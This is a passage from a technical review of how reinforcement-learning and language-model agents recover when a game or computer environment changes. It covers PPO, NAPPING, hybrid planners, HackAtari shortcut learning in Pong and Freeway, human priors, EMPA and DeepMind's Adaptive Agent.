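Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change $\theta$ in proportion to this slope on average. For an undecided agent, with $q=0.5$, the slope is 0.25. For an agent that has learned to fetch the old key 999 times in 1,000, it is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. This agent hardly ever tries the new key, which makes the slope small and means the agent will fail about 1,000 times on average before its first success.

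The agent learns less from those failures than one might expect. PPO also learns to predict the reward, and it adjusts the policy according to the difference between the prediction and the result. Just after the environment changes, the agent predicts success but gets no reward, which weakens the old behaviour. But the prediction soon drops towards zero, and further failures then change the policy very little because the agent already predicts them.

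Xue and colleagues also note that learning a new policy often makes the agent forget what it had learned, so it has to relearn the whole task, including the parts that the change did not affect.

### Exploring more widely

One remedy for an agent that rarely tries anything new is to make it explore. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) compared ordinary PPO with ten versions that explored in different ways. When the working key changed, ordinary PPO needed an average of 1.5 million steps to reach 95% of its best performance on the new task. The fastest version, NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's parameters, needed 0.97 million.

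Even the better figure is three times the 300,000 steps of the original NovGrid test. Balloch's agents had trained for 5 million steps before the key changed, ten times as long as the original agent, which may have made their old behaviour harder to unlearn. The experiments also measured recovery differently, so this explanation is uncertain.

The best exploration method depended on the change. When lava that had been safe to walk on became deadly, ordinary PPO took 2.56 million steps to recover, while RE3, a method that rewards the agent for reaching varied situations, took 0.90 million. ICM, a curiosity method that rewards the agent for finding surprising effects of its own actions, took 7.58 million. Balloch suggests that this reward may steer the agent away from changes it did not cause. In a simulated walking robot whose thigh doubled in length, NoisyNets halved PPO's recovery time from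 3.4 million to 1.7 million steps.

These averages include only runs in which the agent mastered both the old task and the new one, so they leave out agents that never recovered. Like other figures for adaptive efficiency, they also don't show whether agents regained their earlier level of performance.

### Practising in a learned model

An agent can recover with less real practice if it has a world model, an internal account of how its environment works that it can use to predict and plan. For example, changing the key alters one fact about the room but affects many of the agent's decisions. Once the agent corrects that fact in its model, it can rehearse those decisions in simulation.

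*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) presents WorldCloner, a system that learns explicit rules, such as the conditions under which a key opens a door. When an observation contradicts its rules, WorldCloner revises them and trains its policy on imagined episodes that follow the revised rules.

Balloch compared WorldCloner with ordinary PPO and with Dreamer, an agent whose world model is a neural network. After the change of key, Dreamer recovered first, then WorldCloner, then PPO. When lava became harmful, Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted fully in about the same time, but PPO never reached the best possible performance.

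An agent's old habits can also limit its world model. Balloch gives the example of a commuter who has taken the same route for so long that their mental map of the city covers nothing else. When a road closes, the map doesn't help them find another way. An agent's model has the same gap if its training data come mostly from states that its old policy visited.

### Overriding only the actions that fail

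NAPPING (Novelty Adaptation Principles Learning) adds a list of exceptions to a trained network without changing the network itself. Each exception, which Xue and colleagues call an adaptation principle, has roughly the form "in this kind of situation, do $y$ instead of $x$".

To decide what counts as the same kind of situation, NAPPING uses the trained network's own internal representation of a state, which is a list of numbers. Write $m(s)$ for the representation of state $s$. The agent's policy is then

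$$\pi(s)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{old}}(s) & \text{if no principle covers } m(s)\\ \pi_i(m(s)) & \text{if principle } i \text{ covers } m(s)\end{cases}$$

The agent builds up its principles as it plays:

1. The network represents the current state and proposes an action.
2. The agent looks up the stored representation closest to the current one. If it has a principle there for the proposed action, it follows the principle. Otherwise it does what the network proposes.
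3. A scoring function rates the immediate result.
4. If the network's proposal scores below a threshold, the agent stores the representation as the centre of a new region and lists all the other actions as candidates.
5. When it next enters that region, it tries a candidate. It discards candidates that fail and settles on one that works, or on the last one left.
6. If a settled principle later fails in some other state, that state becomes a new centre. This splits the region, and the search starts again in the new part.

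Each point belongs to the region with the nearest centre (a Voronoi diagram). One discovery therefore applies at once to every state the network represents as similar.

Xue and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car whose brakes have weakened. The agent can accelerate, coast or brake, and has learned to accelerate whenever the car ahead is far away. This still works on an empty road, so the agent keeps doing it. Behind a distant slow car, accelerating now turns out badly, so the agent tries coasting, which also fails, and then settles on braking. After these two failures, it will brake in any situation that the network represents as more similar to the distant slow car than to the empty road. The rest of its driving is unchanged.

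NAPPING is much faster than continued training because one failure rules out an action in a whole region, whereas a gradient update would only make the action slightly less likely. The search can still be long if there are many actions. In Angry Birds, a level with five objects offers 70 shots (five targets, two trajectories and seven aiming points), so the agent starts from the shot the network proposed and varies the target first.

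Xue and colleagues also tested NAPPING in three simpler games, with 40 normal and 40 novel episodes in each trial:

- In **CartPole**, the player moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The experimenters varied gravity, the pole's length and other quantities from a tenth to ten times their normal values. A PPO agent with NAPPING regained the maximum score of 200 in fewer than ten novel episodes, judged by the median over 5,000 trials. The versions that continued training in the ordinary way showed no adaptation at all.
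- In **MountainCar**, a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. NAPPING reduced the number of failed novel tasks by 71% for a DQN agent and by 59% for a PPO agent that had been unable to solve even the normal game.
- In **CrossRoad**, the player crosses a road with eight moving cars. The trained agents were perfect until the cars changed their speed, direction or order. With NAPPING they recovered to a success rate of about 50%, and without it they learned nothing useful.

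NAPPING restored performance to its level before the change in the median CartPole trial, but to only about half that level in CrossRoad. The median does not reflect the CartPole trials that went badly, such as those with a very short pole or very strong gravity, some of which may have been impossible.

NAPPING doesn't need a description of the game's rules, but a person must write the scoring function and choose the threshold for each game. It also needs a fixed list of actions and a signal that something has changed. In the three simpler games, a hand-set rule based on the average reward over five episodes provided that signal.

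### Repairing the step that broke

Hybrid agents combine learning with symbolic planning. Their designers list the game's objects and the available actions, along with each action's required conditions and expected effects. A planner uses this description to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If an action stops working, the agent can identify which step failed and what that step was supposed to achieve.

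*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent for a grid game inspired by Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials to make a pogo stick. After each step of its plan, the agent checks whether the expected effects have occurred. If they haven't, it looks for a stored solution to that failure. If there is none, it uses reinforcement learning on the failed step alone.

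In each practice episode, the agent follows its plan up to the failed step and then explores. It can succeed either by achieving what the step was meant to achieve or by reaching a state from which it can skip ahead in the plan. Its reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}+1000 & \text{if it reaches such a state and a plan to the goal exists}\\ -350 & \text{if it reaches such a state but no plan to the goal exists}\\ -1 & \text{for any other step}\end{cases}$$

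The penalty of 350 discourages the agent from getting past the obstacle by using up materials it needs later. To speed up the search, the agent favours the action that failed and any new actions, and the planner sometimes moves it to a new object to start exploring there. Once the agent has learned a solution, it stores the solution and returns to the plan.

In one test, rubber came only from a new kind of tree, and the agent had to stand one cell away from the tree and put a tap in between. The planner's description had no term for "one cell away", so planning alone could not have found the solution. The learner found it by trial and error. A later step then failed because the agent could not break the new tree, and the agent had to solve that too. It needed about 28,500 steps in all and then succeeded in 95% of episodes. Two agents that tried to transfer their old training to the new task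 never solved it.

In another test, the agent had to fetch an axe before it could break trees. RAPid-Learn reached 95% success after about 2,350 steps. The faster transfer agent took 98,000 steps to reach 90%.

### How hybrids and transfer agents compared in NovelGym

In NovelGym, Goel and colleagues compared the same hybrid method with transfer learning on a 13-step version of the pogo stick task. The transfer agents first trained for 4 million steps with rewards for intermediate progress. After the change, the experimenters enlarged the network to fit new objects and actions, copied the old parameters into it and continued training. Both kinds of agent used PPO and had a success rate of 1.00 before the change.

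| Change | Agent | Immediate drop in success rate | Steps to adapt | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | Hybrid | 0.69 | 68,160 | 1.00 |
| | Transfer | 1.00 | 114,240 | 0.97 |
| Trader works only from one cell away | Hybrid | 0.50 | 96,480 | 0.96 |
| | Transfer | 0.94 | 350,880 | 0.96 |
| Fence around the oak logs | Hybrid | 0.41 | 66,400 | 0.95 |
| | Transfer | 1.00 | 701,760 | 0.92 |
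| Crafting table on fire | Hybrid | 1.00 | 252,000 | 0.95 |
| | Transfer | 1.00 | 127,200 | 0.96 |
| Chest with all the ingredients | Hybrid | no change | did not adapt | no change |
| | Transfer | 0.01 | 24,000 | 0.98 |

After the four harmful changes, both kinds of agent regained nearly all of their earlier success rate. The transfer agents needed between 3% and 18% of their original 4 million training steps, which means much of the old training was still useful. That is still 120,000 to 720,000 steps, and Goel and colleagues note that a robot would seldom get so many attempts.

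The hybrids adapted faster to the axe, the trader and the fence, but the transfer agent adapted to the fire in half the time. Goel and colleagues report these figures but also write that the hybrids were faster on every novelty. Adding ICM, the curiosity method that did poorly in Balloch's tests, gave no clear benefit here either. On the fire, it nearly tripled the transfer agent's time, to 372,960 steps.

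The hybrids' solutions were also longer. After the axe change, for instance, the hybrid took about 117 more steps to finish the task than before, and the transfer agent took 63 more. (The printed formula for this measure subtracts in the opposite order, but Goel and colleagues treat lower values as better, which makes sense only if the figures are extra steps.) A hybrid learns a way past the obstacle and then returns to its old plan, even if the change has made another plan better.

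The chest shows this weakness most clearly. An agent that opened it would receive every ingredient for the pogo stick. The hybrid ignored it because it starts learning only when a step fails, and none had. The transfer agents kept learning and finished about three steps sooner than before, which seems a small improvement given that the chest makes most of the gathering unnecessary. The experimenters set these agents' training at a fixed 24,000 steps, since they had no lost performance to recover.

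### Repairing the agent's description of the game

RAPid-Learn learns a replacement for the broken step but doesn't update its description of the game. HYDRA, a planning agent presented in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023), works out how the environment has changed and corrects the description. For example, if the description includes a number for the strength of gravity, such an agent could recover from a change in gravity by finding the new number, and all its later plans would be right again. But it can only make corrections that its planning language can express.

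Xue and colleagues found that OpenMIND, a planning agent similar to HYDRA, performed very unevenly across novelties in the 2022 Angry Birds competition. It had the highest final pass rate of all the agents with the taller slingshot and with a new green object that resembled a pig, but did poorly on other changes.

SAIL-ON also used the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes how evaluators had each agent play a tournament and recorded its share of wins in two ways, over all the games after the change and over those near the end. These measures are much like AUS and AP. One agent adapted by modifying the function it used to evaluate its options during play. According to *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), it won 76% of normal games against three baseline opponents,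 while the next best team's agent won 64%. The adapting agent also led in most settings after a change, but not in its reaction to the hardest category of novelty.

Leading the other teams doesn't show that the agent returned to its own earlier level. Its share of wins also depends heavily on its opponents. When two copies of this agent played against each other and one baseline opponent, each copy won only about 40% of the games. So an agent could keep its share after a change just because its opponents coped as badly as it did.

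More recent work in this tradition aims to reduce the number of observations an agent needs. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) set out to extend traditional AI systems so that they immediately recognise a change that matters to the task and quickly work out its nature from limited evidence.

### Recovering within a single attempt

Language-model agents can change their approach without retraining because they read the result of each action before choosing the next. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested this with agents that carry out tasks on a computer by typing commands. They took a successful run, identified a condition it had relied on, and altered the computer so that the condition no longer held. For example, they might make the folder where the agent had saved its work read-only. The instructions and the test for success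 stayed the same.

In these tests, unlike in NovPhy's trials, the agents start afresh on each attempt and have not practised the normal version. The change contradicts their general expectations about computers. The agents are also frozen, so they don't keep what they learn from one attempt to the next.

On the easiest of three sets of tasks, seven models succeeded on average 84.1% of the time on the normal versions and 53.4% on the altered ones. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, went from 97.0% to 74.5%. That result is probably somewhat inflated, because Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to build the tasks and kept only those it had solved at least once. The models that adapted best used only about two extra turns on average, where a turn is one round of reasoning, action and result.

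When told exactly what had changed, the models recovered an average of 72% of their lost performance, so most of the difficulty was in working out the change themselves. They had often seen evidence of it. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 78% of attempts and Grok in only 47%. The weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed.

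Singh and colleagues then tried to train the ability into Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Ordinary practice on computer tasks raised its success rate on altered tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When half of the practice tasks had altered environments, the rate rose to between 27.6% and 29.5%. It reached 37.9% when the model also had to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting or diagnosing, still well below its 64.3% on normal tasks. Training on a much wider range of tasks may help more. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that a reinforcement-learning agent trained this way learned to adapt about as quickly as human players.

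## Do trained agents fail even when the change makes the game easier?

Trained agents often fail even when the change makes the game easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on altered Atari games meant to be easier than the originals. People improved on 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that held up best, lost more than half its score on 10 of them. But the agents could not learn during the test, so it does not show how quickly they would have recovered.

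Most tests of robustness make the game harder, which can lower the score of an agent that copes well, as in the Angry Birds trials of Pinto and colleagues. Delfosse and colleagues instead looked for changes that make the game easier. To see why this helps, write $J$ for the agent's average score, $J^*$ for the best average score any player could reach, and $g=J^*-J$ for the gap between them. The agent's loss after a change is then

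$$J_{\text{old}}-J_{\text{new}}=(J^*_{\text{old}}-J^*_{\text{new}})+(g_{\text{new}}-g_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose an agent scores 80 in a game where the best possible score is 100, and 50 after the game changes. If the change lowered the best possible score to 60, the agent is now closer to perfect play, with a gap of 10 instead of 20. If 100 is still possible, the gap has grown from 20 to 50, and the whole loss comes from a policy that no longer suits the game. A change that makes the game easier doesn't lower the best possible score, so any loss must come from a wider gap between the agent's score and perfect play.

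Nobody knows the best possible score for most Atari games, so Delfosse and colleagues used human performance to judge whether a change made a game harder. If people do as well or better after the change, the game has probably not become harder. Another check is to train agents on the altered game from the start. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, cite earlier results in which such agents scored as well as agents trained on the original. The altered games were evidently learnable, and the agents that failed on them had learned something too specific to the original.

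The altered games come from HackAtari, a collection built on the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard set of Atari 2600 games for reinforcement-learning research. HackAtari changes a game by editing the console's memory while the game runs. The first version, *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations of 16 games, and the 2025 study had 224 variations of 33 games.

### Following the wrong paddle

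In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the same height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents can learn to position their paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This is shortcut learning, in which an agent succeeds by using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer during training.

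A simplified model shows why training doesn't correct the mistake. Let $b$ be the height of the ball and $e$ the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose the agent moves its own paddle to a weighted average of the two, $a=(1-w)b+we$. It then misses the ball by

$$a-b=w(e-b)$$

While the opponent tracks the ball, $e-b$ is close to zero and the agent hits the ball whatever the value of $w$, so its reward is almost the same whether it follows the ball or the opponent. If the opponent stops 40 pixels above or below the ball, an agent with $w=0$ still hits the ball, but an agent with $w=0.9$ misses by 36 pixels, more than the height of a paddle.

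In HackAtari's "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which should make it easier to beat. Blüml and colleagues found that an agent trained on ordinary screen images won the original game 21–0, the maximum possible margin, but lost to the lazy opponent by about four points on average.

In Freeway, an even simpler case, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. One variation stops all the cars, so there is no traffic to dodge, yet most of the deep agents in the 2025 study did far worse. These agents usually see the last few frames together, which lets them detect motion. They never saw a road full of stationary cars in training, and they may have learned to move forward only in response to certain patterns of traffic.

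In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo, HackAtari can remove the monkeys that get in the way. This makes the climb safer, but the player can no longer earn points by punching them. An agent that had collected most of its points that way would score less even if it climbed well. So a variation can make the game easier but offer fewer points, and human results are needed to show which effect is larger.

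### How people and agents did

Each participant in the human study practised, then played the original game for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained after exclusions according to the paper's appendix, but 134 according to its main text. Delfosse and colleagues had not posted a corrected version by January 2026. Each person probably played only one game, since one took over half an hour, which would mean about nine people per game.

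People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. If scores had been equally likely to rise or fall in each game, they would rise in 13 or more of the 15 games only about 0.4% of the time. But people always played the altered version second, so some of the improvement must be due to practice. Having half the participants play the altered version first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the change.

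The order matters most where the improvement was small. In Pong, people's average score rose from −15.2 to −12.2, but the margins of error overlap, so the scores aren't strong evidence that the lazy opponent is easier, although the rules of the game give good reason to think so. In Ms. Pac-Man, the human scores don't support calling the variation a simplification, so an agent may do worse there partly because the game is harder.

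IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game running in parallel, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents lost more. However, it coped well with the two changes that best illustrate the argument. Its Pong score fell from 9 to 6 when the opponent became lazy, and its Freeway score rose from 33 to 35 when the cars stopped. Deep agents can therefore learn the shortcut in Pong, but not all of them do.

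The study also tested SCoBots, the object-centred agents introduced in the 2024 paper on concept bottlenecks. A SCoBot works from a list of the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to its own paddle. People can read these quantities, so they can see when the agent depends on the opponent's paddle and remove that dependence. SCoBots lost less than 30% of their score on nine of the 15 games and more on the other six, which was still much better than the other agents.

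### Was it a fair comparison?

The agents got no further training on the altered game, while people had 15 minutes to learn it. Before starting, people also saw a screen describing the change, which the agents could not read. A person who did badly for two minutes and then worked out what to do could still finish with a good average score. People's scores on their first attempts would be more comparable to the agents' scores.

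This difference weakens the comparison with people, but it doesn't account for the agents' losses. An agent that had learned to watch the ball would have needed no further practice to play a lazy opponent, and neither should crossing a road that is empty or where traffic has stopped require more practice. According to the study's abstract, the agents lack "zero-shot adaptation", meaning success without practice on the new version, and this is the claim the evidence supports.

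The starting scores also differed. A Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the lowest possible score is −21. The human beginners averaged −15.2, so their score could fall by only another 5.8 points, while the score of an agent that wins 21–0 can fall by 42. A specialist's score is also more vulnerable to change because it depends on the details of its training.

Measuring the size of the drop also hides who is playing better. IMPALA's 6 against the lazy opponent was a loss of 3 points, while people gained 3 and were still 18 points behind it. Across the games, IMPALA remained above the level of an expert human on average even after the changes. Researchers usually express this with the human-normalised score:

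$$\text{HNS}=\frac{S_{\text{agent}}-S_{\text{random}}}{|S_{\text{human}}-S_{\text{random}}|}$$

Random play scores 0 on this scale and the expert scores 1. An agent that falls from 4 to 1.5 loses more than 60% of its score but still beats the expert. Much of its original lead evidently came from habits suited to one version of the game.

The paper's title is much broader than its results. A footnote restricts "intelligence" to a narrow meaning, and the experiment tests only how well trained game-playing policies carry over to altered Atari games. Another group's work gives some support to the more modest claim that deep agents and people play differently. In *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that agents trained on raw pixels do not use what they see the way people do.

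Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) later repeated the frozen-agent part of the test in *JAXtari*, for which they rebuilt the Atari games from scratch so that researchers could edit the rules directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, and the agents' scores fell on most variations, including simplified ones. On several games, agents that learned from pixels failed when only the pictures of the objects changed and the gameplay stayed the same.

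The JAXtari paper interprets such tests more cautiously, acknowledging that some modifications may change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy and so make the comparison ambiguous. It recommends reporting simplifications separately from changes to rewards or to how objects move. The paper confirms that agents are brittle, but it comes from many of the same researchers and had no human participants, so it leaves the human results without an independent replication.

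### Removing the shortcut

If agents fail because they rely on the wrong cue, changing what they see might help. Blüml and colleagues tried this by covering the background so that only the objects remained visible. They tested several kinds of mask. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks turn every object into a plain white box, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate image. They also tested an agent that received no image, only a list of the objects' positions and other properties.

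| What the agent received | Original Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen image | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of objects | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All six agents had perfect scores in the original game, so those scores didn't show which ones depended on the opponent. The agent that received a list of objects learned the worst shortcut. In a list, the opponent's height is as easy to read as the ball's, and the agent apparently used the opponent's.

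Blüml and colleagues explain the masks' success by noting that image-processing networks combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. The ball is the object that touches the agent's paddle, so it becomes the easiest cue to use once the background is gone.

The masks did not help everywhere. In Riverraid, where the player flies a plane along a river, one variation straightens the river. The agent that saw the ordinary image lost 15% of its score, while the masked agents lost between 63% and 67%. The masks hide the riverbanks, so these agents may have memorized the original river's course. Blüml and colleagues also found that the masked agents remained sensitive to changes in the behavior of objects such as the cars in Freeway.

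Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, kept the list of objects but changed how it describes their positions. Instead of giving each object's position on the screen, it gives the position relative to an anchor, usually the player's own character. If the whole scene moves by some amount $d$, the description stays the same because the shift cancels out:

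$$(p_{\text{object}}+d)-(p_{\text{player}}+d)=p_{\text{object}}-p_{\text{player}}$$

In Pong, this gives the agent the ball's distance above or below its paddle, which is the quantity it needs. Derstroff and colleagues tested the idea with an ordinary neural network and with a transformer, which can weigh each object in the list against the others. They trained the agents on 13 original games, then tested them without further training on HackAtari variations of ten of those games and on versions of ten with the picture slightly shifted. The table shows the share of its original score that each agent lost.

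| Agent | Shifted picture | HackAtari variations |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 88% | 7% |
| Screen positions, ordinary network | 44% | 62% |
| Relative positions, ordinary network | 5% | 7% |
| Screen positions, transformer | 50% | 30% |
| Relative positions, transformer | about 1% | 4% |

Shifting the picture and shuffling the order of the objects in the list are especially clean tests because neither changes the game, so neither can change its difficulty. Shuffling lowered the ordinary network's score by 85% to 93% with either kind of position, but had almost no effect on the transformers.

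Using relative positions also removed the Pong shortcut. When the opponent disappeared from the list, the scores of agents that used screen positions fell from 18 to about −20, while agents that used relative positions scored as well as before. The agent that learned from screen images also kept its score, but it could still see the opponent, so its result doesn't show whether it relied on the opponent.

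The image agent's low average loss of 7% on the HackAtari variations seems to contradict the 2025 study. But most of the variations were different, and so was the scoring method. Derstroff and colleagues average only the middle half of the results, which stops a few extreme values from dominating but also hides failures in one or two games. For example, the image agent's average doesn't reflect its fall from 285 to 46 in Frostbite when the ice floes were moved to supposedly easier positions. Nor do the averages reflect scores on the second level of Ms. Pac-Man, where the image agent fell from 3,907 to 466 and the transformer with relative positions fell from 2,449 to 214.

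The method also depends on people choosing a suitable anchor. In Tag, a chasing game made for the study, the transformer caught its target about 22 times per 500 steps when positions were relative to the player, but less than once when they were relative to an irrelevant moving object.

Together, these experiments suggest that SCoBots held up better because they use relations between objects, not simply because they work with objects. An agent given only a list of objects' screen positions can be more brittle than one given only pixels.

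Another option is to repair an agent after training. In *Kintsugi*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) represent a policy as executable rules that can be edited when they prove faulty. Researchers can also vary the game during training so that the shortcut stops working. If the Pong opponent sometimes stood still, $e-b$ would no longer stay close to zero, and an agent that followed the opponent's paddle would lose points until it learned to watch the ball. The JAXtari paper proposes this kind of training and provides software fast enough to make it practical, but does not test whether it works.

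## Why do people adapt in so few attempts, and can training give agents the same ability?

People adapt quickly largely because they begin every new game with ideas, called priors, about objects, gravity, causes and goals. An agent can also have priors, either built in by its designers or learned by training on a vast range of tasks. Agents of both kinds have learned unfamiliar games about as fast as people. Researchers disagree about whether broad training gives an agent a general ability to learn or just makes fewer things unfamiliar to it.

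### What people know before they start

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much these ideas help by hiding the cues that people use. In the game, the player climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The researchers told players to finish quickly using the arrow keys but did not explain the goal. A new group of 120 people played each version.

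| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
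| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players did even worse when appearances were misleading, such as when the enemy looked like a coin and the key looked like spikes.

The most useful ideas were also the most general: distinct objects are worth visiting, and things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity within another few months, but cannot recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until about 18 to 24 months.

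Knowledge of gravity mattered less. When the researchers turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, people took about 3 minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect. This fits NovPhy's results, where people coped well with inverted gravity. But these players had never played the normal version, so they had to set aside only everyday expectations, not a habit learned in the game.

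Hiding cues might also have made the pictures harder to process. To check, the researchers ran a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. The agent needed about 4 million actions with or without most of the cues. It learned more slowly only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because image-processing networks have a built-in form of the assumption that similar things look alike.

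People's prior knowledge does not explain all of their advantage. They made roughly 3,000 key presses a minute in the smaller game. At that rate, they would make about 60,000 in 20 minutes, still far fewer than the agent's 4 million. The actual number for the hardest version is probably higher, because many players gave up. But these players could still use what they knew about physics and controls, so the difference does not measure general learning ability alone.

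Priors can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as they did.

### Building the assumptions in

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave an agent some of the assumptions that people start with. Their Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA) builds a world model that is an explicit theory of the game's rules. The theory describes how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game.

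EMPA compares possible theories by Bayes' rule. Write $\theta$ for a theory, $s$ for the game states seen so far and $a$ for the actions taken. Then

$$p(\theta\mid s,a)\propto p(s\mid\theta,a)\,p(\theta)$$

Every theory starts with the same probability $p(\theta)$, so the best theory is the one that makes the observed events most likely. A game with ten kinds of object has more than $3.6\times10^{37}$ possible theories. EMPA can still choose among them after a few observations because it assumes that only contact causes events and that objects of the same kind behave alike. If touching one red block is fatal, EMPA infers that touching any red block is fatal.

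EMPA chooses its moves by simulating the options with its current best theory. It favours moves that win, make progress towards winning, or bring together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch. It may therefore plan a long route just to find out what a block does. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this way of exploring with mostly random exploration, EMPA failed at many of the games.

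They compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games, with 20 people playing each game. All objects appeared as plain coloured blocks, so neither people nor agents could recognise a key by its shape. The researchers defined learning efficiency as

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}}\times\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN, an improved version of the deep Q-network, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and did not win another within a million. If we count steps up to the last win, EMPA's efficiency is at least $1\times5/1{,}000$, or 0.005. Double DQN's is $0.4\times2/250{,}000$, or 0.0000032, which is about 1,600 times lower.

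EMPA learned more efficiently than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games and was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79. Double DQN was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games, partly because people usually finished within 1,000 actions, when agents like Double DQN are still acting at random.

However, EMPA started with a large advantage. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and its theories were written in the same description language as the games, so the correct rules were usually among the theories it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may work less well in environments that match its assumptions less closely.

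One of those assumptions would be a handicap in a novelty trial. EMPA takes it for granted that an interaction always has the same effect, and the games' rules never changed during play. A simplified calculation shows the problem. Suppose either a yellow or a blue key can open a door, and the agent allows a probability $\varepsilon$ for an event that contradicts the true rule. After $n$ observations that favour yellow and then $m$ that favour blue, the odds in favour of blue are

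$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-n}$$

After 50 observations of the yellow key working, the agent needs 51 of the blue key working before it prefers the new rule. Suppose it also allows a 1% chance that the rule changed after the fiftieth observation. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the odds that the rule changed are $99^{m-1}$ after $m$ contrary observations, which is even after one and 99 to 1 after two. A prior that allows for rule changes is therefore valuable. The experimenters' questions gave NovPhy's human players good reason to think the rules could change.

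EMPA can also learn only the rules that its description language can express. TheoryCoder, the agent in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), uses Python instead. A language model writes a program that predicts the effect of each action, and revises the program when a prediction fails. TheoryCoder can therefore represent many more kinds of rule than EMPA, but the researchers still gave it general actions such as "move to" in advance.

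### Learning how to learn

Meta-learning is an attempt to get the same speed without designing the assumptions by hand. An agent trains on many different tasks and so gets better at learning new ones. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), the largest demonstration of this in reinforcement learning.

AdA plays in a simulated 3D world. A task might be to hold a black cube when no black cube exists. Hidden rules determine which objects combine to make one and which combinations destroy the ingredients. The task generator can produce more than $10^{40}$ tasks, and DeepMind sampled 25 billion of them for training. AdA attempts the same task up to six times in a row, and each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every attempt, but AdA's memory lasts until the task changes.

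Let $\phi$ be the agent's parameters, $h_t$ everything in its memory at time $t$, and $R_i$ its reward on attempt $i$. Training looks for the parameters that maximise the expected total reward over all $k$ attempts at a randomly drawn task $M$:

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\phi(\,\cdot\mid h_t)$$

This rewards an agent for using what it found out on earlier attempts. In one of the test tasks, an object is behind one of two doors, and the agent only has time to reach one. Over six attempts, an agent with no memory of earlier attempts finds the object three times on average. An agent that remembers averages 5.5, because it only has to guess on the first attempt. Over billions of tasks, training favours parameters that make the agent experiment, remember the result and act on it.

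AdA's parameters are frozen at test time, but it can still adapt because it keeps learning in memory. The frozen Atari agents had no comparable training in learning from earlier attempts.

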